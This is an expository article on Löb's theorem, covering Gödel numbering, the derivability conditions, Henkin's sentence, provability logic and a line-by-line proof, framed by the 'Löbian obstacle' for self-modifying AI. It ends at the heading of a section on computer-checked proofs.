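# Löb's theorem and self-modifying AI: what it says, why it is hard to explain, and whether a lay version is possible

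## What does it mean for a system to reason about its own proofs?

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Roughly, a system can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements that it already proves. AI safety researchers became interested in the theorem when they imagined an AI program that rewrites its own code, and accepts a rewrite only after proving that the new version will act well. Such a program seems to need a general assurance that whatever its new version proves is true, and Löb's theorem appears to prevent it from getting one. The researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

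The theorem and the obstacle both rest on a few ideas from 1930s logic, starting with the formal system.

### A proof that a machine can check

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms (starting statements) together with inference rules (permitted steps from old statements to new ones). A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. It proves the last statement in the list. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules.

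*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* (Fenner, 2007) describes the procedure as a program that reads two text files, one holding a statement and the other a supposed proof of it, and outputs "yes" or "no". Fenner thinks a student who did well in a compilers course could write it in a few weeks. The program doesn't use the meaning of the statements. For example, the most familiar rule, modus ponens, leads from A and A → B ("if A, then B") to B, and the program can check that step by comparing strings of symbols.

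Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a symbol for zero and a stroke for "the next number", so 2 is 0′′ and 4 is 0′′′′. Seven axioms govern the stroke, addition and multiplication. The rest express induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it. Each property that the language can express has its own induction axiom, so there are infinitely many, but a machine can still recognise each one by its form.

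Here is a complete proof in PA that 2 + 2 = 4, from Trinity College Dublin's lecture notes *A formal proof*, with some brackets removed. The sign ∀ means "for every".

1. ∀x (x + 0 = x). This is an axiom.
2. 0′′ + 0 = 0′′. Put 0′′ for x in line 1.
3. (0′′ + 0)′ = 0′′′. Add a stroke to both sides of line 2.
4. ∀x ∀y (x + y′ = (x + y)′). This is an axiom.
5. ∀y (0′′ + y′ = (0′′ + y)′). Put 0′′ for x in line 4.
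6. 0′′ + 0′ = (0′′ + 0)′. Put 0 for y in line 5.
7. 0′′ + 0′ = 0′′′. Combine lines 3 and 6.
8. (0′′ + 0′)′ = 0′′′′. Add a stroke to both sides of line 7.
9. 0′′ + 0′′ = (0′′ + 0′)′. Put 0′ for y in line 5.
10. 0′′ + 0′′ = 0′′′′. Combine lines 8 and 9.

A companion page, Trinity College Dublin's *Formal proofs*, uses different logical rules and proves the same equation in 23 lines. A proof is always a proof in a particular system. Below, "provable" means provable in PA unless the text names another system.

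### From proofs to numbers

PA's language has zero, the stroke, plus, times, equals and some logical signs, but no word for "proof" or "sentence". In 1931, Kurt Gödel gave every sentence and proof a code number, so that a question about proofs becomes a question about numbers.

One of many workable codings, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, first assigns each symbol a number: 0 gets 1, the stroke gets 2, + gets 3, = gets 5, and so on. It then codes a string by taking the prime numbers in order, raising each to the number of the symbol in that position, and multiplying the results. The symbols in 0 = 0 have the numbers 1, 5 and 1, so the string's code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Since every number factors into primes in only one way, a machine can also recover the string from its code. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², so its symbols are those numbered 1 and 2,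 which spell 0′.

The string 0′′ + 0′′ = 0′′′′ has thirteen symbols, so its code uses the first thirteen primes:

2¹ × 3² × 5² × 7³ × 11¹ × 13² × 17² × 19⁵ × 23¹ × 29² × 31² × 37² × 41²

This comes to a number of 31 digits. Call it m. The same trick works again one level up. A proof is a list of strings, each string now has a code, and those codes can serve as exponents in their turn. The ten-line proof above therefore has a code number too. Call it n. Nobody could write n out, since its last factor alone is 29 raised to the power m, but it is a perfectly definite number. (The letters come from Charry (2024), in *Kurt Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a short lay account that treats "1 + 1 = 2" in the same way.)

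A machine can test whether x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y by decoding both numbers and running the proof checker. For any relation that a machine can test in this way, there is a formula of arithmetic that is true of exactly the numbers that stand in that relation. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives a much simpler example, the property of coding a variable. The textbook gives variables the codes 2¹², 2¹⁴, 2¹⁶ and so on, so "n codes a variable" amounts to "there is a y such that n = 2^(12 + 2y)". This formula refers only to numbers, and so does the far longer formula for proofs, Prf(x, y).

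Prf lets us define provability. The symbol ∃ means "there is", so ∃x Prf(x, m) is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when PA has a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. Logicians shorten it to □(2 + 2 = 4). In general, □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence meaning "there is a proof of φ", and the box is called the provability predicate. Schwarz warns that this shorthand is slightly misleading because □φ appears to contain φ itself, when it contains only the numeral for φ's code.

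To say that PA "reasons about its own proofs" means only that PA derives strings by rule, and that some of those strings, under the coding, are true or false depending on what PA can derive. Charry concedes in a footnote that talk of a theory describing itself is unrealistic personification.

### Five things to keep apart

Ordinary speech slides between a sentence, the fact it expresses and the claim that someone could prove it. Here the slide is fatal. With 2 + 2 = 4 as the example:

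| Item | In the example |
|---|---|
| The sentence | The string 0′′ + 0′′ = 0′′′′ |
| Its truth | The fact that two and two make four, which held before anyone devised PA |
| Its quotation | The numeral for m, which is a name for the sentence and so neither true nor false |
| A particular proof | The ten lines above, whose code is n |
| The claim that some proof exists | □(2 + 2 = 4), that is, ∃x Prf(x, m) |

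None of the five fails in this example, which makes them hard to tell apart. The differences are easier to see with 2 + 2 = 5. That sentence exists and has a code number, and □(2 + 2 = 5) is also a well-formed sentence of arithmetic. But 2 + 2 = 5 is false, and if PA is free of contradiction, it has no proof, so □(2 + 2 = 5) is false too.

The last two rows also differ from each other. Prf(n, m) is about one specific number, and a calculation settles whether it holds. The boxed sentence states only that some number satisfies the relation, without specifying which.

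The box also differs from the turnstile, ⊢. "PA ⊢ φ" means that PA proves φ, and is a statement we make about PA from outside. □φ is a sentence in PA's own language, and PA might prove it, prove its negation or do neither. Boolos (1994), in *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable*, describes the difference as grammatical, since the turnstile is a verb phrase of our language, while putting a box on a sentence of the theory yields another sentence of the theory. The two signs can occur together, as in "PA ⊢ □(2 + 2 = 4)", which means that PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4 has a proof.

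### Consistency and soundness

A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. PA proves ¬(0 = 1), where ¬ means "not", so if it also proved 0 = 1, it would be inconsistent. Conversely, if PA were inconsistent, it would prove 0 = 1, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. PA is therefore consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. This is a fact about PA, and the sentence ¬□(0 = 1) expresses it within arithmetic.

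Fenner turns this into a program that checks every possible text, shortest first, for a correct proof of a contradiction. If the system is inconsistent, the program eventually finds one and stops. If the system is consistent, the program runs forever, but running it for any finite time doesn't show that it will never stop.

A system is sound if it proves only true sentences. (Logicians also call a set of logical rules "sound" if it proves only logically valid sentences, which is a different property.) Every sound system is consistent, because a contradiction always contains a falsehood, but a consistent system can still prove false sentences, as an example below shows.

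Could PA express its own soundness? One would like a single sentence, "everything provable is true", but the language of arithmetic has no formula for "is true". The nearest substitute is a separate statement for each sentence φ:

□φ → φ

Each statement has the form "if φ is provable, then φ". The infinite collection of these statements is called the soundness schema. If PA is sound, every statement in the schema is true, but whether PA *proves* a given one depends on φ, as two cases show.

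PA proves □(2 + 2 = 4) → 2 + 2 = 4 because it already proves 2 + 2 = 4, and an "if … then" statement follows from its second half, whatever the first half is.

When φ is 0 = 1, the soundness schema gives □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. PA proves that 0 = 1 is false, and a conditional with a false second half is true only if its first half is also false. PA can therefore prove that this instance is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that PA never proves 0 = 1. So a system that proved the whole schema for itself would also prove its own consistency.

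### Three facts about the box

We can reason with □ without looking inside the enormous formula it abbreviates, relying almost entirely on three facts that logicians call the derivability conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a clumsier set of conditions in 1939 to prove Gödel's second theorem, and Löb put them into their modern form in his own work.

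**D1.** If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Any proof of φ has a code number, such as n for the ten lines above. Checking that this number codes a proof of φ is a finite calculation, and PA can carry out any finite calculation. PA then infers "some number codes a proof of φ" from "this number codes a proof of φ".

**D2.** PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). If "φ implies ψ" is provable and φ is provable, then ψ is provable. Writing the two proofs one after the other and adding ψ as the last line, by modus ponens, gives a proof of ψ. PA can prove that this always works.

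**D3.** PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. If φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. This looks like D1 again, but D1 is a fact that people establish about PA from outside, and it applies only when PA really does prove φ. D3 is a theorem of PA, and PA proves it for every φ, including sentences that have no proof. The reason to believe it is that the argument for D1 uses nothing except finite strings and calculations, so PA can reproduce that argument. Writing this out is laborious: Schwarz puts it at about a dozen pages of "tedious tinkering" and refers the reader to a book by Boolos. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on incompleteness swaps the labels D2 and D3.)

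This list does not include the schema □φ → φ. A weaker rule does hold if PA is sound. If PA ⊢ □φ, then PA ⊢ φ, because soundness makes □φ true, which means that a proof of φ exists in PA. But this argument takes place outside PA and assumes PA's soundness, so it does not give PA a proof of □φ → φ.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it can prove its own consistency. For PA:

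If PA is consistent, then PA does not prove ¬□(0 = 1).

The theorem gives no particular reason to doubt PA. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one asserting its own consistency, so a proof within PA that PA is consistent would be no reason to trust it. Other systems can prove PA's consistency. For example, PA with ¬□(0 = 1) added as an axiom proves it in one line. This larger system cannot prove its own consistency. Proving that takes another axiom, and Schwarz follows the resulting sequence of systems through infinitely many steps.

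Adding the opposite axiom, □(0 = 1), to PA gives a system that is consistent but unsound. If PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□(0 = 1), so the new axiom contradicts nothing that PA proves. But the axiom is false, because PA does not prove 0 = 1.

A false claim that a proof exists can be consistent with the axioms of PA because the axioms hold for other structures as well as for the ordinary numbers. These structures contain the ordinary numbers and extra elements that come after all of them. In some of them, an extra element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it corresponds to no list of lines that anyone could write down. A theorem of PA has to hold in every structure that satisfies the axioms, including these.

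Boolos points out that if PA is consistent, there is no sentence, 0 = 1 or any other, that it can prove to be unprovable. Since everything follows from a contradiction, PA proves 0 = 1 → φ for any sentence φ. By D1 it proves □(0 = 1 → φ), and by D2 it then proves □(0 = 1) → □φ. The contrapositive is ¬□φ → ¬□(0 = 1). So if PA proved that φ is unprovable, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

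PA proves □φ → φ whenever it proves φ. If PA proves ¬φ, then also proving □φ → φ would let it prove ¬□φ, which it cannot do if it is consistent. Löb's theorem settles whether PA proves □φ → φ when it proves neither φ nor ¬φ.

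## What does Löb's theorem say?

In 1952, the American logician Leon Henkin asked readers of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* a question about one peculiar sentence. Löb found the theorem while working on that question.

### Henkin's question

In 1931 Gödel found a way to build sentences that refer to themselves. For any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that its own code number has that property. Gödel used the property of not being provable, and got a sentence G for which

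PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G

where ↔ means "if and only if". If PA is consistent, it does not prove G. That makes ¬□G true, and so G is true as well.

Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H for which

PA ⊢ H ↔ □H

Roughly, H means "I am provable". Is it?

The meaning of H doesn't settle whether PA proves it. If PA proves H, then □H is true, so H is true. If PA does not prove H, then □H is false, so H is false. Neither case gives an obvious contradiction. We can rule out only a proof of ¬H, because PA would then also prove ¬□H, and a consistent PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, think Henkin probably saw this, since the published question asks only whether the sentence is provable or independent (neither provable nor refutable).

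They also argue that nobody in 1952 had good reason to expect a single answer. A different coding, or a different formula for "provable", produces a different sentence H, and some of these sentences might have been provable and others not.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula. He counted a formula as expressing provability if PA proves it of exactly those numbers that code PA's theorems. Such a formula can be rigged. A simple way, which Henkin suggested and Halbach and Visser set out, uses a sentence with code number s that amounts to "s = s, or s codes a provable sentence". PA proves this sentence because s = s. We can call a number "listed" if it equals s or codes a provable sentence. Since s itself codes a provable sentence, the listed numbers are exactly the codes of provable sentences, and "listed" passes Kreisel's test. The sentence numbered s is the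 claim that s is listed, so it asserts its own provability in this sense, and PA proves it.

A second formula, "x codes a provable sentence and x ≠ t", gives the opposite result. Here t is the code number of a sentence that amounts to "t codes a provable sentence and t ≠ t", so the sentence attributes the formula's property to itself. PA refutes this sentence. Since the sentence has no proof, the formula is true of the same numbers as "x codes a provable sentence" and passes the test too.

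In a 1954 review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that "provable or equal to s" expresses a different proposition from "provable", even though the two are true of the same numbers. The question about the ordinary provability formula was still open.

*Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb 1955) answers Henkin's question by showing that PA proves H. The proof needs only a few properties that any reasonable provability formula has, and Löb didn't try to say which formulas really express provability. On Halbach and Visser's analysis, the three derivability conditions, D1 to D3, are enough, so the answer is the same for every coding and every formula that meets them. The result doesn't cover Kreisel's second formula, which violates D2.

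Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence. In a footnote to the published paper, Löb credits the referee with suggesting a more general result. Visser later asked Kreisel who the referee had been. Kreisel said it must have been Henkin, and Henkin confirmed it.

### Three forms of the theorem

The equivalence H ↔ □H has two halves, H → □H and □H → H. Löb's argument uses only the second, so it works for any sentence φ at all, self-referential or not, as long as PA proves □φ → φ. Stated as a rule, the theorem is:

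If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

This is a statement about PA, made from outside. If one sentence is among PA's theorems, then so is another. (It does not mean that PA proves (□φ → φ) → φ. With 0 = 1 for φ, that would amount to PA proving its own inconsistency.)

The second form is a statement inside the system:

PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ

The sentence that PA proves here means that if there is a proof of □φ → φ, then there is a proof of φ. PA proves this for every φ, including sentences that have no proof. The rule is a fact about PA, while the internal form is a theorem of PA to the same effect. D1 and D3 differ in the same way.

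The rule follows from the internal form. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. By D1, PA proves □(□φ → φ). The internal form then gives □φ, and modus ponens with the original assumption gives φ. Halbach and Visser also derive the internal form from the rule. They show that PA proves "if the internal form is provable, then it holds", and then apply the rule to the internal form.

The third form is the contrapositive of the rule:

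If PA does not prove φ, then PA does not prove □φ → φ.

This is logically the same rule, stated as a limit on PA rather than as a way to get new theorems. Gödel had identified part of this limit in 1933, when he remarked that no system containing arithmetic can prove the whole soundness schema for itself, since it cannot prove the instance for 0 = 1. That left open how many other instances are unprovable. Löb showed that PA proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ, and in those cases the implication is trivial.

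### Four cases

Assuming that PA is sound, the theorem gives these results for four sentences:

| φ | Is φ true? | Does PA prove φ? | Is □φ → φ true? | Does PA prove □φ → φ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 = 1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Goodstein's theorem | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Henkin's sentence H | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The conditional "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4" is trivial, and "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to PA's consistency.

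Goodstein's theorem belongs to the group that ordinary reasoning about conditionals can't settle, since PA proves neither the theorem nor its negation. It concerns certain sequences of whole numbers. To start one, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents as sums of powers of 2, and continue until nothing changes. Kirby and Paris (1982), in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*, use the example of 266:

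266 = 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2

To get the next number, change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in the same way with powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. The number after 266 is about 10³⁸, and the one after that is about 10⁶¹⁶.

The sequence that starts from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, while the one from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83. The sequence from 4 keeps growing for a very long time, but Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every one of these sequences eventually reaches 0. The number of steps it takes from 4 has more than 121 million digits.

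The proof uses infinite ordinals, which continue the counting order beyond all the natural numbers. At each stage, the proof replaces the current base (2, then 3, then 4) with ω, the first infinite ordinal. Changing the base doesn't change the resulting ordinal, since every base is replaced by ω, but subtracting 1 always gives a smaller ordinal. A decreasing sequence of ordinals can't go on forever, so the original sequence must reach 0.

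Kirby and Paris showed that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, and they traced this to the immense time the sequences take to reach 0. Cichon (1983) gave a shorter proof of the same result in *A short proof of two recently discovered independence results*. For any particular starting number, PA can prove that the sequence reaches 0, because a long enough calculation shows it, but PA cannot prove the general statement that every such sequence does.

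Now let φ be Goodstein's theorem. The conditional □φ → φ is true because φ is true. It also seems weak, since it means only that the sequences reach 0 if PA proves that they do. But by Löb's theorem, PA could prove the conditional only if it proved Goodstein's theorem, and it doesn't.

Henkin's sentence H is built to be equivalent to □H in PA, so PA proves □H → H. We can establish this without knowing whether H has a proof. Löb's theorem then implies that PA proves H, so □H is true, and therefore H is true too.

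### Gödel's second theorem in three lines

Löb's theorem gives a very short proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose PA ⊢ ¬□(0 = 1).
2. Then PA ⊢ □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because a conditional follows from the negation of its first half.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ 0 = 1, so PA is inconsistent.

A consistent PA therefore does not prove its own consistency. This proof is short because it relies on Löb's theorem and the derivability conditions, which themselves take work to prove. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, report only one earlier computer-checked proof of Gödel's second theorem, from 2015, and describe its details as tedious. They extended that proof to cover Löb's theorem.

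Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's, by applying Gödel's theorem to PA with an extra axiom. Logicians aren't sure who noticed this first. In *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, Smorynski (2012) recalls rediscovering the argument at a conference in about 1974 and hearing from the logician Dana Scott that Kreisel had found it decades before. Kreisel denied ever having seen it, and Boolos credited it to Saul Kripke.

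### What the theorem does not rule out

The instances of □φ → φ that PA does not prove can still all be true, so Löb's theorem does not show that PA is unsound.

The theorem still allows other systems to prove that PA is sound. The simplest way is to add every instance of □φ → φ to PA as a new axiom, with □ still meaning "provable in PA". The resulting system, PA⁺, proves each instance of PA's soundness schema in one line. Doing this in set theory requires more machinery. There, one can define truth for sentences of arithmetic, prove that PA's axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth, and conclude that all of PA's theorems are true.

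But PA⁺ has more axioms than PA, so "provable in PA⁺" is a different formula and needs its own box. Löb's theorem applies to that box too, so PA⁺ proves "if PA⁺ proves φ, then φ" only when it proves φ. The same holds for set theory and for any other system that meets the derivability conditions and can express self-referential sentences. Such a system can prove the soundness of some weaker systems, but it can't prove its own unless it is inconsistent.

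The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), thinks logicians accept this too easily. An axiom system for arithmetic is supposed to capture the truths of arithmetic, and "if φ is provable, then φ" looks true because of what "prove" means. Priest points to unusual systems that do prove every instance of it. They use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence. These systems prove all the truths of arithmetic, and Löb's argument fails in them. They also prove some contradictions, including both G and ¬G, and they give up modus ponens. When Priest wrote, it was not known whether they prove Henkin's sentence.

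That is a lot to give up for the soundness schema. Someone who has proofs of A and of A → B in such a system can't conclude B, and most uses of proof depend on that step.

### The logic of provability

Löb's theorem turned out to be the last of a short list of laws that make up GL, a modal logic named after Gödel and Löb. A modal logic adds an operator such as "necessarily" to ordinary logic. In GL the operator is □, read as "it is provable that". The formulas also contain letters such as p and q, which stand for any sentences, and the usual signs for "not", "and", "or" and "if".

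GL's axioms are the basic truths of ordinary logic together with two principles about the box:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), which is D2.
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is the internal form of Löb's theorem.

Its rules are modus ponens and the step from A to □A, which corresponds to D1. D3 is not among the axioms because it follows from the rest, as the logician Dick de Jongh showed.

The formula □A → A is missing for a different reason. It is a central axiom in many logics of knowledge, since whatever a person knows is true, but adding it to GL would make GL inconsistent. If A is a contradiction, the new axiom gives □A → A, the second rule turns this into □(□A → A), Löb's principle gives □A, and the new axiom then gives the contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb's principle first appeared in print as a modal formula in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of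 ethics, which did not deal with arithmetic.

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that the list is complete. A translation of a GL formula into arithmetic replaces each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and □ with PA's provability predicate. By Solovay's theorem, GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every translation of it. The forward direction is easy because PA proves all translations of the axioms and the rules preserve this. For the hard direction, Solovay took any formula that GL does not prove and constructed sentences of arithmetic that give it a translation PA does not prove.

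For example, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, "either p is provable or its negation is" (∨ means "or"). By Solovay's theorem, there is a sentence of arithmetic for which PA does not prove the corresponding claim. PA can neither prove nor refute that sentence, because if it did either, it would also prove the claim, by D1.

GL is also far easier to work with than PA. A program can decide, for any formula, whether GL proves it, while no program can do this for all the sentences of PA. And GL makes some self-reference unnecessary. De Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that if a sentence is defined as equivalent to a formula in which it occurs only inside boxes, then it is provably equivalent to some formula without self-reference. For example, Gödel's G is provably equivalent to "PA is consistent", and Henkin's H is provably equivalent to 0 = 0.

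GL cannot express "for every number", and V. A. Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no reasonable set of axioms captures the laws of provability once the language includes such phrases. GL is also the right logic for many systems besides PA, so it doesn't distinguish PA from them. But within GL's language, every general law about provability that PA can prove follows from D1, D2 and Löb's theorem.

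## How is the theorem proved?

The proof of Löb's theorem has almost the same structure as a paradox that the American logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. The paradox seems to prove any statement, including that Santa Claus exists.

### The Santa Claus sentence

Let C be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Here is the argument:

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then things are as C describes: if C is true, then Santa Claus exists.
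3. By lines 1 and 2, Santa Claus exists.
4. So if C is true, then Santa Claus exists. (Lines 1 to 3 got to Santa Claus from the supposition that C is true, so this conditional holds without the supposition.)
5. Line 4 is C itself, so C is true.
6. By lines 4 and 5, Santa Claus exists.

Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein point out in *Löb's Theorem* (2016) that the same argument works for "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus does not exist", so something must be wrong. But the bad step is hard to find. The argument uses modus ponens, the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes, and a rule called contraction, which leads from A → (A → B) to A → B. It needs contraction because it uses the supposition in line 1 twice, once to get line 2 and once to get line 3, while the supposition appears only once in line 4.

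Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". To do that in arithmetic, we first need a way to write "this sentence".

### How a sentence can refer to itself

PA has no word for "this". It gets the same effect from the diagonal lemma, the general form of the construction that Gödel used for the sentence G:

For every formula θ(x) with one open place x, there is a sentence D such that PA ⊢ D ↔ θ(⌜D⌝).

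Here ⌜D⌝ is the numeral for D's code number. Gödel proved only a special case. According to *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq* (Bailitis, 2024), Rudolf Carnap was the first to think of constructing self-referential formulas in general.

It may seem that D would have to contain a copy of itself, and so be longer than itself. Programmers meet the same worry when they try to write a program that prints its own code. Gross and colleagues give this solution in the language Python:

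```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name T. The template has a hole, marked %s, where its own text belongs. The second line fills the hole with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above. (In the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single % sign.) The program can therefore print itself without containing a full copy of itself.

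The diagonal lemma works the same way, by filling a formula's open place with the formula's own code number. If "x is even" had the code number 500, the result would be "500 is even". We can call this self-filling. It is a mechanical operation on strings, so arithmetic can express it.

Now take any property θ, and let β(x) be the formula

"self-filling the formula with code number x gives a sentence with the property θ".

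Let b be the code number of this formula, and let D be β(b), the result of self-filling β. Then D amounts to "self-filling the formula with code number b gives a sentence with the property θ". The formula with code number b is β, and self-filling β gives D, so D is equivalent to "D has the property θ". PA can prove this equivalence because it can carry out the calculation. The number b corresponds to the quoted template.

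For Löb's theorem, choose any sentence φ and let θ be the property "if the sentence with code number x is provable, then φ". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L, the Löb sentence, for which

PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ)

If φ meant that Santa Claus exists, L would be the Santa Claus sentence with "provable" in place of "true".

### The derivation

Suppose PA ⊢ □φ → φ, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. We want to show that PA ⊢ φ. Every formula in the table is a theorem of PA, and D1, D2 and D3 are the derivability conditions.

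| Line | PA proves | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ" | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | If L holds and L is provable, then φ | Half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Line 2 is provable | D1 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then φ" | D2, line 3 |
| 5 | □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ) | If "if L is provable, then φ" is provable, and "L is provable" is provable, then φ is provable | D2 |
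| 6 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | If L is provable, and "L is provable" is provable, then φ is provable | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → □□L | If L is provable, then "L is provable" is provable | D3 |
| 8 | □L → (□L → □φ) | If L is provable, then, if L is provable, φ is provable | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □L → □φ | If L is provable, then φ is provable | Contraction |
| 10 | □L → φ | If L is provable, then φ | Line 9 and **the hypothesis □φ → φ** |
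| 11 | L | L | Line 10 and the other half of line 1 |
| 12 | □L | L is provable | D1, line 11 |
| 13 | φ | φ | Lines 10 and 12, modus ponens |

The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 10. Lines 1 to 9 hold for every φ, true or false. For example, if φ is 0 = 1, then L is equivalent to ¬□L, so L is Gödel's sentence G, and line 9 becomes "if G is provable, then PA is inconsistent". If φ is Goodstein's theorem, line 9 is still a theorem of PA, but the derivation stops there because PA does not prove □φ → φ, which line 10 needs.

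Line 12 shows why the theorem is a rule about PA and why PA does not in general prove (□φ → φ) → φ. The line uses D1, which applies only to sentences that PA has proved. If we only assumed □φ → φ, line 11 would give L under that assumption, but we could not then infer □L.

The internal form of the theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, takes a few more steps. If we assume □φ → φ, line 9 gives □L → φ, and therefore L. So PA proves (□φ → φ) → L without any hypothesis. D1 and D2 turn this into □(□φ → φ) → □L, and line 9 leads from □L to □φ.

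### Why truth gives a paradox and provability a theorem

If T(A) stands for "A is true", the principle about truth in the Santa Claus argument is T(A) ↔ A, for every sentence A. Applied to C, it gives T(C) → (T(C) → Santa Claus exists) in one step. Contraction removes the repeated condition, leaving T(C) → Santa Claus exists, which is what C says. The other direction of the principle then gives T(C), and it follows that Santa Claus exists. The argument assumes nothing about Santa Claus, so it would work for any sentence.

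Provability doesn't obey either half of this principle in general, since PA proves neither □A → A for every A nor A → □A for every A. So Löb's proof can't infer L directly from □L. Lines 3 to 9 show that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. Getting from □φ to φ then requires the theorem's hypothesis, □φ → φ, which PA proves only for some sentences φ.

To write the original Santa Claus sentence in arithmetic, we would need a formula True(x) for which PA proves A ↔ True(⌜A⌝) for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma would then give us C, and Curry's argument would be a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. So if PA is consistent, no such formula exists. This is a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem, from the 1930s, that arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

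Gross and colleagues explain the difference by returning to the self-printing program. They imagine one Python function that builds "if this sentence is provable, then X" and another that builds "if this sentence is true, then X". The first function needs only a quoted copy of the sentence, so it finishes. The second has to evaluate the quoted text to get the statement it expresses, but evaluating that text requires evaluating it again, and so on, so the function never stops.

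### Is the difference principled?

Graham Priest thinks the line between the two cases is "razor thin". In the Inference essay, he writes Q for either "true" or "provable" and shows that both proofs follow the same steps: build a sentence S equivalent to Q(S) → A, derive Q(S) → (Q(S) → A), contract, and apply modus ponens twice. Most logicians accept the logical steps in both cases, so they blame the paradox on the principle about truth, which they think fails for some sentences.

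Priest objects that provability doesn't fit this diagnosis. On the usual view, some instances of the truth principle are not true, whereas every instance of □A → A for PA is true, though PA can't prove some of them. There is also an informal paradox about proof. Let G be "G is not provable". If G is provable, then it is true, so it is not provable. Hence G is not provable. But this argument is a proof of G, so G is provable. In PA the argument fails at its first step, because PA does not prove □G → G. Priest finds this unsatisfying and wants a system that proves every instance of □A → A.

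In such a system, some step of Löb's proof must fail, and Priest sees two candidates, contraction and modus ponens. Arithmetic without contraction would probably lose many standard results about numbers, so Priest prefers the systems without modus ponens described in the previous section. In those systems, A → B means "not A, or B". If A and its negation both hold, then A → B holds whatever B is, so A and A → B together give no reason to accept B.

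A letter to the editors of Inference agrees that the usual treatment of the two arguments is poorly motivated, but rejects this remedy. Priest relies on the fact that these systems prove every truth of arithmetic. The proof of that fact uses mathematical induction and reaches its conclusion by modus ponens, so someone who gives up modus ponens can't rely on it. The letter also points out that "provable" has changed meaning. We can see from outside that every arithmetical truth holds in such a system, but the system itself contains nothing like the chain of steps in the table above.

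The second point seems more serious, because mathematicians who accept modus ponens can verify Priest's result by their own standards, even if Priest has trouble endorsing the proof.

Priest's starting point, that "if A is provable, then A" is true because of what "prove" means, is also open to doubt. It is plausible for the everyday word, but □ means only that a derivation exists from certain fixed axioms. PA with the false axiom □(0 = 1) added has its own box, defined in the same way, and some instances of □A → A are false for that box. The instances for PA are true because PA's axioms are true, which the meaning of □ does not guarantee.

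### Checking the proof by computer

The derivation is thirteen lines long, but it assumes the diagonal lemma and the three derivability conditions. Computer-checked proofs show how much work it takes to prove those.

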